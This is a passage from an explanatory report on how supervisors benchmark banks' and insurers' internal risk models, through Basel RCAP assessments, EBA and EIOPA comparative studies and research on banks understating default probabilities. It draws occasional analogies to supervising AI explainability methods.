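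The United States nevertheless did better overall, as Jones (2014) reported for Reuters in *Europe barely passes global bank rules test*. The handbook's current guidance on overall grades would lead to the same ordering. The EU had one component with the lowest grade, so its overall grade could hardly be more than one step higher, while the United States had no component graded that low. The overall grades alone don't show that the EU had more fully compliant components.

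European officials had objected to the Committee's findings before. When the Committee published a preliminary assessment in 2012, Fox Business reported in *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* that it had "touched a raw nerve" in Brussels. The European Commission's response in 2014 was more diplomatic. Its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* welcomed the programme but pointed out that the EU applied the rules to all of its 8,000 banks, although the Committee had designed them for large international ones. The think tank Bruegel was less sympathetic, arguing in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* that better compliance would serve the EU's own long-term interest.

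The Commission's point is fair, but the Committee wanted to know whether large banks in different countries were subject to the same minimum rules. Applying the rules to thousands of small savings banks doesn't make up for a missing charge on a large bank's derivatives. The grade is therefore of little use for comparing how much of each banking system the rules protect. Any programme that graded explainability rules would run into the same dispute, for instance if one country had strict rules for a few large banks and another had looser rules for every lender.

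The Committee is now grading countries again, on the final Basel III reforms, most of which it agreed in December 2017. The Committee reports that 47% of member jurisdictions had fully implemented the standards by the end of September 2026, and it published its first assessments of the leverage ratio, a simpler capital measure, in October. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) lists Hong Kong's grade for risk-weighted assets as due at the end of 2026, but those for the EU, the United States and Switzerland are not due until the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after the main agreement. On a similar timetable, assessors of AI rules would probably be grading requirements for models that banks had long since replaced.

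### How an estimate of default becomes capital

Even if two countries have identical rules, their banks can hold different amounts of capital, because banks that use the IRB approach supply some of the numbers themselves. A formula in the Basel Framework calculates the capital requirement for a corporate loan, mainly from the probability of default (PD), the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default (LGD), and the loan's remaining maturity in years (M).

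The formula estimates how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. It then subtracts the losses that the bank expects in an average year, which provisions should cover. What remains is the unexpected loss that capital has to absorb. The calculation has five steps:

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

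b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K = LGD × (D − PD) × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and is higher for safer companies. D is the default rate in the bad year, N is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and G is its inverse. The term b adjusts for maturity, since a longer loan has more time to deteriorate. K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan. The last step multiplies K by 12.5 because the minimum capital ratio is 8%, and 1/0.08 = 12.5.

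Suppose two banks each lend 100 million to the same firm for two and a half years, and both assume an LGD of 45%. Bank A estimates the firm's PD at 0.5% and Bank B at 1%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---:|---:|
| PD | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correlation (R) | 0.213 | 0.193 |
| Default rate in the bad year (D) | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Unexpected loss, LGD × (D − PD) | 4.17% | 5.86% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.33 | 1.26 |
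| Capital requirement (K) | 5.57% | 7.39% |
| **Risk weight** | **69.6%** | **92.3%** |
| **Minimum capital on the loan** | **5.57 million** | **7.39 million** |

Bank B needs about 1.8 million (a third) more capital than Bank A for the same loan. If each bank held 7 million of capital against it, Bank A would report a capital ratio of 10.1% on the loan and Bank B would report 7.6%. An investor would think Bank A was much better protected, although both would lose the same amount if the firm failed.

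It could take a long time to find out which bank is right. With 300 similar borrowers, Bank A would expect one or two defaults a year and Bank B would expect three. A few good or bad years could easily hide a difference of that size, so both estimates might pass their supervisors' checks.

The formula is more sensitive to LGD than to PD. Doubling the PD raised the requirement by a third, but doubling the LGD would double it, because K is proportional to LGD. If Bank A assumed it would lose 30% of the loan instead of 45%, its requirement would fall from 5.57 million to 3.71 million.

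The formula converts disagreements between banks into differences in capital, so supervisors can ignore a difference in PD that changes capital by 1% and investigate one that changes it by a third. They have no equivalent formula for explanations. If one team attributes 40% of a refusal to income and another attributes 25%, supervisors can't calculate whether the difference matters to the applicant or the bank.

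### Giving trading desks the same portfolio

The most direct way to find out how much models disagree is to run many of them on the same positions. The Committee first did this for market risk, the risk of losing money on traded assets when prices move. Its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*, published in January 2013, reports the results for 15 internationally active banks. The banks ran their models on 26 made-up portfolios, most of them simple, over 20 trading days.

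The Committee ran a second exercise in mid-2013 and published the results that December in another report titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). The exercise covered 17 banks in nine jurisdictions and 42 portfolios, including more complex products. Supervisors also visited six of the banks to ask how their models worked. The banks mainly reported value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. They also reported VaR for a period of market stress and, for most portfolios, a separate charge for defaults and credit downgrades.

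For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was between 24% and 30% of the average. If the average requirement were 10 million, a bank one standard deviation below it would hold 7.0 to 7.6 million, and a bank one standard deviation above it would hold 12.4 to 13.0 million. The banks disagreed more about some individual positions, but those differences mattered less once the positions were combined.

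The banks also disagreed about how much diversification reduces risk. For the portfolio that combined all the others, the reduction in VaR ranged from 60% to 87%. If the risks of the separate positions added up to 100, one bank would put the whole portfolio's risk at 40 and another at 13.

The Committee then tested where the differences in VaR came from. It recalculated each bank's figure using the same length of historical data, treatment of time horizons and method of picking the 1% loss. Variation fell by about a third. The rest came from the profit and loss histories that the banks had calculated for the portfolios. These histories depend on many smaller choices about how to value each product, which are much harder to standardise than a data period. Rules that fixed the most visible settings of an explanation method might similarly remove some of the disagreement but leave most of it.

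Supervisors also contributed to the variation. They multiply the model's output by a factor they choose, and two banks with the same VaR can face different factors. This mattered less in the second exercise because the supervisors' factors had become more similar. The Committee attributed the vast majority of the remaining variation to modelling choices that the Basel standards allowed.

For some complex credit products, the rules set a minimum charge using a calculation that was supposed to be standardised. Its results varied more between banks than any of the model-based measures, because every bank used its own modelled inputs. A standard explainability score could fail in the same way if each firm chose its own data or reference case.

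The Committee cautioned that results from hypothetical portfolios show only potential variation in capital, not actual variation, because banks may not hold those positions. A bank whose model gives an unusual result for commodity options may rarely trade them, so the result would have little effect on its actual capital ratio. But a bank could also concentrate its trading where its model is most lenient, which would make the effect larger. The Committee also didn't judge which models were correct or how much variation would be acceptable.

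The Basel Committee also did not want to eliminate the variation. If every bank used the same model, they might all misjudge a risk at once and sell the same assets together. This is a reason to tolerate some differences even when the underlying risk is identical. The same reasoning applies to explanations to some extent. If every lender had to use SHAP, a weakness in SHAP would affect every lender's file, and no other method would be in use to reveal it.

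### How much of the variation reflects risk

Most of a typical bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) come from lending, so the Committee's comparison of credit models mattered more for capital ratios. The Committee published the first results in July 2013, using supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. It found that most of the variation in credit RWA came from differences in the kinds of assets banks held, as the rules intend, but that differences in bank and supervisory practice also had a material effect.

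To isolate differences in bank practice, the Committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of the same sovereign, bank and corporate exposures. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky they were. For example, two banks could both rank a firm 20th out of 100, while one put its probability of default at 0.5% and the other at 1%. The ranking would be enough to decide which loans to make first, but the capital a bank must hold depends on the probability itself.

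At the extremes, these differences in modelling practice alone could move a bank's capital ratio from a 10% benchmark to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Most banks fell within a narrower range. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments, perhaps because governments so rarely default.

The distinction between ranking and level would also be useful for explanations. Two SHAP reports might both rank income first and existing debt second but give quite different percentages. Agreement on ranking might be enough for a letter to a refused applicant, which lists only the main reasons. A supervisor checking whether a model relied too heavily on one input would need the percentages.

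A European study earlier that year gave a less reassuring picture than the Committee's. The EBA (2013), the EU's banking authority, examined 89 banks from 16 countries using data from December 2011. For each bank it calculated a "global charge":

Global charge = (RWA + 12.5 × expected loss) / exposure

The measure adds expected losses because banks using the IRB approach face a requirement for those too. Among all but the most extreme banks at each end, the charge varied by 70 percentage points. The EBA then adjusted for the share of each bank's lending assessed with internal models, the risk weights on the rest, the mix of borrowers and the share of loans already in default. This reduced the gap to 29.1 points, a fall of 58%. For the 20 largest banks the fall was 48%, and the EBA concluded that these factors explained about half of the differences.

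Whether a difference is explained does not determine whether it is justified. The explained half includes differences in how banks classify defaulted loans and in which portfolios supervisors let them leave out of their models, and the EBA suspected that some of these came from practice. The unexplained half includes real differences in risk, since one bank's corporate borrowers may be safer than another's.

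Common exposures work well for governments and multinational companies, because many banks know the same borrowers. They work less well for mortgages and small-business loans, which are mostly local, so the Basel Committee compared banks' estimates for these loans with what later happened to their own borrowers. Its *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covered the retail and small-business lending of 35 major banks. On average, the banks' estimates of probability of default (PD) were reasonably close to actual default rates. Their estimates of loss given default (LGD) and similar inputs were less closely related to actual losses.

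Gaps at individual banks were much larger than the averages, partly because of local conditions. The Committee also collected data from 37 banks on exposure at default, which is how much a borrower will owe when it defaults. This amount is hard to predict for products like credit cards, because people often borrow more before they default. Some of the banks' estimates had no empirical support, and some relied on data from unrelated types of lending. The Committee could discover this only by asking how the banks had arrived at their numbers. A supervisor who collected only the final scores from explanation tests would miss similar problems.

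### Ten years of benchmarking in the EU

The Committee has not yet repeated these comparisons under the final Basel III rules, because too few countries have fully implemented those rules. The EU has continued its own comparisons. EU law requires supervisors to compare banks' estimates every year, investigate those that differ sharply from their peers', and correct any that lower a bank's capital requirement without a difference in risk to justify it. The EBA (2026) published the latest results in June, using data from the end of 2024 and including about ten years of banks' estimates.

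For corporate loans, the EBA followed the same 40 banks throughout, and the range of their average PDs narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The EBA says this range contains 95% of the banks, but the widest range it defines runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would contain about 90%. The middle half of the banks hardly moved. Nearly all of the convergence came from banks at the extremes, as one would expect if supervisors pressed outliers and left the other banks alone.

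The effect on capital is smaller than the effect on PDs. If the bottom of the PD range was 0.5% in both years, the top fell from 4% to 3%. With an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the IRB formula gives risk weights of 70% for a PD of 0.5%, 128% for 3% and 140% for 4%. The range of PDs would have narrowed by 29% but the range of risk weights by only about 16%, because each additional point of PD adds less capital than the one before.

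Variation in LGD shows no clear trend, or at most a slight decline for some types of loan. It matters because capital depends strongly on LGD. Among banks that made their own LGD estimates for companies other than small businesses, a tenth had averages below 19% and a tenth above 42%. At a PD of 0.5%, a loan of 100 million would require 2.4 million of capital with an LGD of 19% and 5.2 million with an LGD of 42%.

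Some of that gap is legitimate. A bank with good collateral loses less when a borrower defaults, and courts in some countries help creditors recover their money faster. The EBA tested the first explanation by comparing banks' LGDs with the size of their corporate loans relative to the collateral. Collateral explained only 15% of the variation, and LGDs ranged from 10% to 40% even among banks with broadly similar levels of collateral. This doesn't prove that the rest comes from modelling, since total collateral is a crude measure that doesn't capture quality.

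PDs are easier to check because the EBA can compare them with default rates over ten years. It sorted banks into four groups by their past default rates. Groups with more defaults generally had higher PDs, as expected, but the PDs overlapped heavily between groups, and some neighbouring groups were hard to tell apart. The EBA concluded that past defaults alone did not seem to justify the spread in PDs. It plans to look for the causes over the next few years, which may include the length of banks' data and the safety margins they add.

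Banks produce a second set of estimates under the IFRS 9 accounting standard. The EBA compared the two sets at 42 banks that estimated their own PDs and LGDs for corporate loans. At the median bank, the accounting PD was 81% of the regulatory one, but it was below 38% at a tenth of the banks and above 175% at another tenth. A bank can properly have two very different estimates for much the same borrowers, because accounting estimates respond more to the current economy and regulatory ones include safety margins and minimum values.

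The accounting estimates also differed more between banks. The standard deviation of corporate PDs was 74% of the average for the accounting estimates, compared with 40% for the regulatory ones. Supervisors have spent years standardising the regulatory estimates, partly through the EBA's programme to repair banks' models, so the comparison is some evidence that detailed common rules reduce variation. However, accounting estimates are also supposed to move more with the economy, which could explain part of the gap.

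Market-risk models have converged further in some respects. The EBA (2026) reported that VaR variation across 43 banks remained historically low, although stressed VaR and the charge for defaults and downgrades still varied more. Under the new standardised approach, where the rules fix most of the calculation, the average variation in the main component was only 8%. Banks using a prescribed method will produce more similar figures, but those figures may reflect their actual risks less well.

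The EBA also asked national supervisors to assess the credit results, and received questionnaires covering 87 institutions. On average, the supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios they judged 10–13% of the estimates unjustifiably low, while the share they judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Random modelling errors would be about as likely to raise capital as to lower it, so the imbalance could mean that banks prefer lower estimates. But supervisors also have more reason to object to an estimate that is too low, so the figures don't show that banks underestimated deliberately.

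In 49% of the responses, supervisors said they had not used the benchmarks to identify new cases of underestimation. According to the EBA, they were in many cases already addressing the problems through existing measures. This is plausible because the exercise covers many of the same banks every year. A first comparison of AI explanations would probably reveal more that was new to supervisors, because nobody has yet identified the outliers among firms.

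## How EIOPA compares insurers' models and national supervision

Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, each insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Most calculate this amount with a standard formula, but an insurer can use its own internal model if its national supervisor approves it. EIOPA compares the approved models and issues guidance, while national authorities decide whether to approve a model or demand changes.

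These authorities all apply the same EU rules, so differences in the written rules matter less here than in the Basel assessments, where they take up much of the assessors' time. EIOPA's studies mostly show how differently insurers model the same risks and how much variation supervisors accept.

### How the annual study works

In 2018 EIOPA's board decided to compare insurers' models of market and credit risk every year. EIOPA's *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) describes the method. Every participant receives the same list of made-up bonds, shares, properties and derivatives, along with ten portfolios that combine some of them. Seven portfolios each imitate the typical investments of insurers in one country. For example, the Italian portfolio is 56% Italian government bonds. An eighth represents insurers' euro investments overall, and the last two are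 one of only government bonds and one of only corporate bonds.

Each insurer runs its model on the instruments and portfolios. It reports their starting value, the values that the model simulates for a year later, and the loss that the model expects to exceed only once in 200 years. EIOPA then calculates a risk charge:

Risk charge = one-year loss at the 99.5% level / starting value

If a portfolio starts at 100 million and the model puts the loss at 18 million, the risk charge is 18%.

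Assets alone give a misleading picture of insurance risk. When interest rates rise, an insurer's bonds lose value, but so do the future payments it owes policyholders. The study therefore also combines five of the portfolios with simplified liabilities of different lengths.

Insurers also rate how relevant each instrument is to their business. An insurer with no investments in British offices has little reason to model them carefully, so most of the detailed comparisons leave out insurers with no exposure to the instrument. This partly addresses a weakness of the Basel Committee's trading exercises, in which banks could produce odd results for products they rarely traded.

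According to EIOPA's *Market and Credit Risk Comparative Study YE2024*, insurers had to submit their data to their national supervisors by 30 May 2025, and the supervisors had to report to EIOPA by 30 June. A joint team from EIOPA and the national authorities checks the data, asks for corrections and prepares feedback on how each insurer compares with its peers. The national supervisor can then ask an insurer with unusual results to justify them, which has sometimes led to a change in the insurer's model.

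The public sees much less than supervisors do. EIOPA withholds any figure based on fewer than four insurers and publishes a full report only every other year. Insurers submitted another round of data in May 2026, but EIOPA's *Market and Credit Risk Comparative Study YE2025* (2026) confirms that EIOPA will not publish a report on it.

### Where insurers' models disagree

The latest public results appeared in April 2026 and use data from the end of 2024. EIOPA (2026) found "moderate to significant dispersion in some asset model outputs" among 22 participants from seven member states, who held nearly all the euro investments of insurers with this kind of model. It attributed part of the dispersion to model and business features that supervisors already knew about. EIOPA described the end-2022 results, from 20 participants, in almost the same words.

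The pattern across asset classes also looks similar. Esposito (2026), in *EIOPA’s Year-End 2024 Study on Market and Credit Risk Confirms the Need*, summarised the newer report for the consultancy iason:

| | End of 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Models differed more as credit ratings fell, and substantially for BB-rated bonds | Models differed more for lower-rated bonds |
| Government bonds | Small differences for Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium; larger for Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy | Larger differences for certain countries |
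| Shares | Small differences for major indices, larger for strategic stakes in other insurers | Same pattern |
| Property | Larger differences than for major share indices | Same pattern |
| Physical climate risk | No participant modelled it explicitly for property | Almost none modelled it explicitly |

The 2022 figures show how large these differences can be. For the ten asset portfolios, the gap between the insurers at the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from 6.9 to 12.0 percentage points and averaged 9.7. It was widest for the two portfolios made up entirely of government or corporate bonds. On 100 million of corporate bonds, one of these two insurers would therefore expect to lose 12 million more in a bad year than the other, and a quarter of the participants would expect to lose even more.

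Once the study included liabilities, the gap fell to between 3.8 and 9.7% of total assets. But the insurers in these simplified examples had only about 13 million of net assets for every 100 million of investments, so a gap of 3.8 million equals 29% of net assets, and a gap of 9.7 million equals 75%. EIOPA warns against treating these figures as actual capital requirements, because the simplified liabilities leave out features such as guarantees to policyholders.

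The gap can change from one edition to the next even if insurers haven't changed their models. The asset results mostly varied more at the end of 2022 than in earlier editions, which EIOPA attributes to higher interest rates. Models that had differed only slightly when rates were low produced larger shocks, and differed more, when rates rose.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a risk. Two participants held no capital against government bonds and instead checked whether a cash shortage would force them to sell, presumably because a temporary fall in price matters less to an insurer that can wait for repayment. Other insurers modelled the fall in price and held capital against it. Approved models used both approaches, and more data would not show which was right.

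The models also differed in how often bad outcomes coincided. EIOPA looked at the extra interest that investors demand on AA-rated and BBB-rated corporate bonds, and calculated how often both would have one of their worst 20% of outcomes in the same year. This would happen 4% of the time if the two were unrelated and 20% if they always moved together. Across the middle half of the models, the figure ranged from 8.9% to 20%. Under a common statistical assumption, 8.7% corresponds to a correlation of 50%, so some insurers treated the two kinds of bond as moderately related and others treated them as almost interchangeable.

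To measure how much such assumptions mattered, EIOPA kept one insurer's estimates for the individual instruments but combined them using each of the other participants' assumptions in turn about how the instruments move together. If the insurer's own assumptions give a much lower loss than nearly everyone else's, its supervisor knows to ask about them. The test is imperfect because insurers choose the two parts of a model together, but it locates a disagreement much more precisely than comparing final results does.

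### Why the averages are not targets

EIOPA says that insurers should not adjust their models to match its statistics. One reason is that the sample has only 20 participants, so a quarter of it is five insurers, and one company's new model could noticeably move the published range. The test portfolios also differ from what insurers own, and the test liabilities are much simpler than real ones. EIOPA adds that a variety of models can reflect risks better and make insurers less likely to act as a herd.

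An insurer's model can also differ from others because it is better. In the 2022 data, participants with larger holdings of Dutch homes tended to use lower risk charges for them than the whole sample. EIOPA suggested that insurers with large investments in a market might model it in more detail. If so, raising their charges to match the average would have replaced careful estimates with rougher ones from companies that owned little Dutch property.

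Treating the median as a target could also reduce capital without any new information about risk. For example, five insurers might have risk charges of 20%, 24%, 26%, 29% and 33% for the same portfolio. If the two with the highest charges cut them to the median of 26% and the others keep theirs, the average charge falls from 26.4% to 24.4%, even though the drop in the range from 13 points to 6 looks like successful convergence. The next edition would then use these lower figures as its benchmark, and it would be harder to notice if all five insurers had underestimated the same risk.

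Supervisors may push in the other direction, because they worry more about low capital requirements than high ones. In a separate study of non-life insurance, EIOPA's team held discussions with insurers whose capital fell below the 25th percentile in at least one of five years. Some companies will always be below the 25th percentile, however prudent the sector is. Questioning them is harmless if the supervisor accepts a good explanation. But if insurers learn that moving towards the middle is the easiest way to avoid questions, they will treat the benchmark as a target, even if EIOPA doesn't call it one.

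### When insurers define or combine risks differently

EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) found a large difference that had little to do with how risky insurers thought their business was. The study covered 75 insurers in 31 groups, using data from 2016 to 2020. Because models of motor, fire and similar insurance are less standardised than models of market risk, it compared insurers' results for their own business and divided each capital requirement by a measure of the insurer's size, such as its premiums.

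For premium risk, broadly the risk that premiums won't cover future claims and expenses, 90% of the results were between 5.5% and 32.7%. Two insurers reported negative capital requirements. Some figures were unusually low mainly because some insurers counted expected profits from future business and others didn't.

An insurer might expect a profit of 8 million but stand to lose 12 million in a one-in-200 year. If it ignores the expected profit, its capital requirement is the difference between the two results, or 20 million. If it counts the profit, it only has to cover the loss of 12 million. A more profitable insurer might expect to make 25 million and still make 5 million in the bad year. Its requirement would be 20 million if it ignored the expected profit and minus 5 million if it counted it, even though its results are just as uncertain as the first insurer's.

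EIOPA recalculated every insurer's figure without expected profits. The negative requirements disappeared, and the results varied less. Insurers that counted expected profits were no more profitable overall than the rest, and EIOPA concluded that the practice "unlevels the playing field" in their favour. EIOPA could make this correction only because insurers had reported points from their whole range of simulated profits and losses, not just a single capital figure.

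The non-life study also split each requirement into two parts:

Capital / volume of business = (standard deviation / volume) × (capital / standard deviation)

The first part measures how much results vary for a given volume of business. The second measures how much capital the insurer holds for each unit of that variation, and depends on how extreme the bad years are. For fire insurance, the standard formula multiplies 8% by 3, which gives a requirement of 24% of premiums. An insurer that estimated 6% and 2.8 would need 16.8%. EIOPA found that when insurers had low requirements, the first part was usually low, while the second was often close to normal. A supervisor would know to ask these insurers for evidence that their claims were that stable.

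EIOPA's *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) looked at how insurers add separate risks together. A flood and a stock market crash probably won't happen in the same year, so an insurer can hold less capital than the two risks would need separately. If each risk requires 100 million and the standard formula's method assumes a correlation of 0.25, the total is:

√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) = 158 million

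With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 173 million, or almost 10% more. Insurers rarely have enough data from extreme years to show which correlation is right, so they rely partly on expert judgement.

The study used data from the end of 2019 and found that insurers' methods of combining risks had widely different effects on capital, even among companies with similar businesses. Results were consistent within 14 of the 17 insurance groups examined, whose subsidiaries often share a method. Differences between groups could be larger, although some of those comparisons involved few companies. National supervisors could explain most of the outliers by the insurer's risks, its modelling choices or the study's assumptions, but as with the EBA's results for banks, explaining a difference doesn't necessarily justify it.

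### One rulebook and many supervisors

Supervisors also disagreed with one another about expected profits. Solvency II lets an insurer use a different measure of risk if policyholders get equivalent protection and a supervisor approves it. Supervisors had therefore accepted two approaches that could produce very different requirements. The 2018 edition of the non-life study identified the problem and made it a priority. When EIOPA published the second edition in January 2024, national authorities were still following it up with individual insurers, and the supervisory community was analysing it further.

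Supervisors also differ in how many insurers they exempt from parts of regular reporting. The exempt companies can make up no more than 20% of the national market. An EIOPA report covering 2024 and early 2025 found that only 5.13% of individual insurers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had full or partial relief from annual reporting, while Norway exempted more than half of its insurers. A small insurer could therefore face different paperwork across the border under the same directive, though exempting so many may be sensible in a market with many tiny companies.

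EIOPA has several ways to reduce such differences, and most of them rely on persuasion. It can issue guidelines, which national authorities must either follow or publicly decline to follow. It also organises peer reviews, in which staff from EIOPA and other national authorities examine how supervisors apply a particular rule. The reviewers recommend improvements and check progress after two years. Peer reviews therefore cover what supervisors do once the rules are written, which the Basel Committee's country grades leave out.

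EIOPA can also publish opinions on specific modelling problems. One concerns the volatility adjustment, which lets insurers discount their liabilities at a higher rate when bond prices fall because investors demand more interest. Nine of the 20 participants in the 2022 study used models that anticipated this relief, and this significantly lowered their risk charges. According to iason, EIOPA tells supervisors in the opinion to check whether the adjustment is consistent with the rest of the model. Insurers can depart from EIOPA's own method to avoid bad incentives, but they must explain their approach publicly and disclose what their results would be without the adjustment, so readers can compare insurers that use different methods.

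EIOPA's stronger powers apply in narrower circumstances. If a national authority breaches EU law, EIOPA can investigate and recommend a remedy. If the authority still doesn't comply, the European Commission can issue a formal opinion, and EIOPA may eventually address a decision directly to the insurer. EIOPA can also issue a binding decision to settle some disputes between supervisors, such as whether to approve a model for an insurance group that operates in several countries. These powers are of little use when a supervisor has made a lenient but lawful judgement and no other authority has challenged it.

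National supervisors will still approve insurers' models under the revised Solvency II directive, which member states must apply from 30 January 2027. The directive introduces common criteria for identifying small and simple insurers that qualify for lighter requirements, which may reduce differences in how supervisors treat them. Insurers with internal models will also have to report regularly to supervisors how much capital the standard formula would require. The directive also calls for closer cooperation between an insurer's home supervisor and those in other countries where it does a lot of business.

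### Local judgement and central review

There are good reasons to leave approval with national supervisors. They can read a model's documentation, question the people who built it and inspect the insurer on site, whereas EIOPA's studies mainly compare outputs. A Dutch supervisor is also likely to know more about Dutch mortgages than a committee that sees them only as one line in a benchmark comparison. National authorities found explanations for most of the diversification outliers, which suggests that central reviewers would often raise false alarms if they acted on the statistics alone.

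But a national supervisor has few models to compare. The 22 participants in the latest market-risk study came from seven countries, about three each. A supervisor with three models can't easily tell whether a risk charge of 20% is unusually low, particularly if all three insurers learned from the same consultants. It may also hesitate to impose a stricter standard than its neighbours do. An insurer licensed in one country can sell policies throughout the European Economic Area, so customers elsewhere depend on the home supervisor's judgement without any say in it.

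Currently, EIOPA compares models and national authorities decide what to do. This compromise works best when an insurer is unusual for local reasons, and less well when supervisors disagree about a definition, such as whether expected profits should reduce a capital requirement. That question doesn't depend on local knowledge, and a supervisor that has already approved the practice has little reason to reopen it. A central decision would be better there, but moving more decisions to EIOPA would not remove national interests, because the heads of the national authorities are the voting members of its main decision-making board.

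## How banks exploited internal models and how regulators responded

Comparisons of banks' models show that risk estimates differ, but not whether some banks choose low ones to save capital. Banks have an obvious incentive to do so under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, because they make the estimates themselves and a lower estimate reduces the capital they must hold.

Slightly underestimating a borrower's probability of default (PD) can considerably reduce the capital a bank has to hold, and a few good years are enough to hide the bias. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) calculated in *The limits of model-based regulation* that if a bank put a company's PD at 0.38% when the true figure was 0.49%, it would hold 5.19 of capital for every 100 of unsecured lending instead of 5.85.

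Researchers can't observe a bank's intentions, so they check whether its errors in estimating risk get bigger when it runs short of capital or when a low estimate saves it more money. Honest errors shouldn't grow under those conditions.

### Two estimates for the same German company

When Germany introduced the IRB approach in 2007, supervisors approved banks' models one at a time, and a bank could move a loan portfolio to the new rules only once its model had passed. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its PDs and others whose capital didn't. It estimated PDs for both. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups at the 45 German banks that had opted for the IRB approach, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million:

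| Average, 2008–2012 | PD affects capital | PD doesn't affect capital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported PD | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Interest rate | 8.76% | 7.92% |

Banks underestimated the probability of default for loans where the estimate affected their capital requirements and overestimated it for loans where it didn't. They also charged more interest on the first group, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their estimates implied.

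The two groups might have contained different kinds of company, so the researchers also compared loans to the same company in the same year. Banks should assign similar PDs to the same company even for different loans, because a German company that defaults on one loan generally counts as being in default on all of them. But PDs were 22–29% lower when they affected capital requirements.

The bias was largest for the safest borrowers, where the capital formula is steepest and underestimating the PD reduces required capital the most. For the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest PDs, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Using the actual default rate would have raised the capital required for an unsecured loan of 100 from 1.9 to 6.1. For the quarter with the highest PDs, it would have risen only from 13.5 to 14.3. Banks with less capital also reported lower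 PDs for the same company than better-capitalised banks.

Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion, or 76%, to the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans. This figure is less certain than the same-company comparison, because the period included a recession and PDs are supposed to reflect a long-run average. Still, the same banks didn't underestimate defaults on their other loans during the recession.

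The main rival explanation is a "winner's curse". Suppose three banks honestly put a company's PD at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The most optimistic bank may offer the best terms and win the business, so only the 0.3% appears in the register. The timing of the bias fits this account, because the bias was worse for new loans, and banks didn't cut the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the IRB approach. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before. But the timing is also consistent with banks leaving loan officers' doubts about new borrowers out of their models, which supervisors would be unlikely to notice.

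The higher interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew they were understating risk, since a bank that thought a borrower was safe would have little reason to charge more. But the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts for a small part of the sample, and a high rate can reflect weak competition as well as risk. The researchers don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they accept that some of the bias may have been unconscious.

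### Several US banks and one loan

US supervisors collect the probabilities of default (PDs) that different banks assign to the same syndicated loan, a large loan that several lenders share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these data for 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median PD for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

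Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs), although some banks may simply be more cautious than others. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. Cutting the PD of a typical loan from 1.5% to 0.8% would lower its risk weight from 90% to 75%.

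Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations for why banks with little capital reported lower PDs. The pattern held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it wasn't just due to some banks having managers who are relaxed about risk. It was at least as strong among the banks that arranged the loans. Those banks have other reasons to take part, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from banks joining loans they consider unusually safe. It was also stronger for private companies, which have less public information available to contradict a low estimate. And the PDs of banks with little capital explained the interest rates they charged less well, as one would expect if the banks priced loans using information they left out of their PDs.

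The study doesn't show which PDs were accurate, because it compares banks with one another and not with later defaults. If all 15 banks had halved their PDs, the median would have halved too, and the comparison wouldn't have revealed the bias. Supervisors who only compared firms' AI explanations with one another would also miss any bias the firms shared. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their PDs didn't yet determine their capital, although they had good reason to develop models that would produce low requirements later.

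Banks often disagreed honestly, too. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often assigned very different PDs to the same loan, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. It is therefore hard to infer a motive from two banks' disagreement about a single loan. Lenders seem to treat disagreement as a warning. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that loans on which banks' PDs differed more carried higher interest rates, even after accounting for borrower and loan risk.

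### Trading losses

Trading risk is easier to check because the outcome is visible every day. An "exception", a day on which a bank loses more than its value-at-risk (VaR), should occur on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. This rate should be the same for cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a higher VaR.

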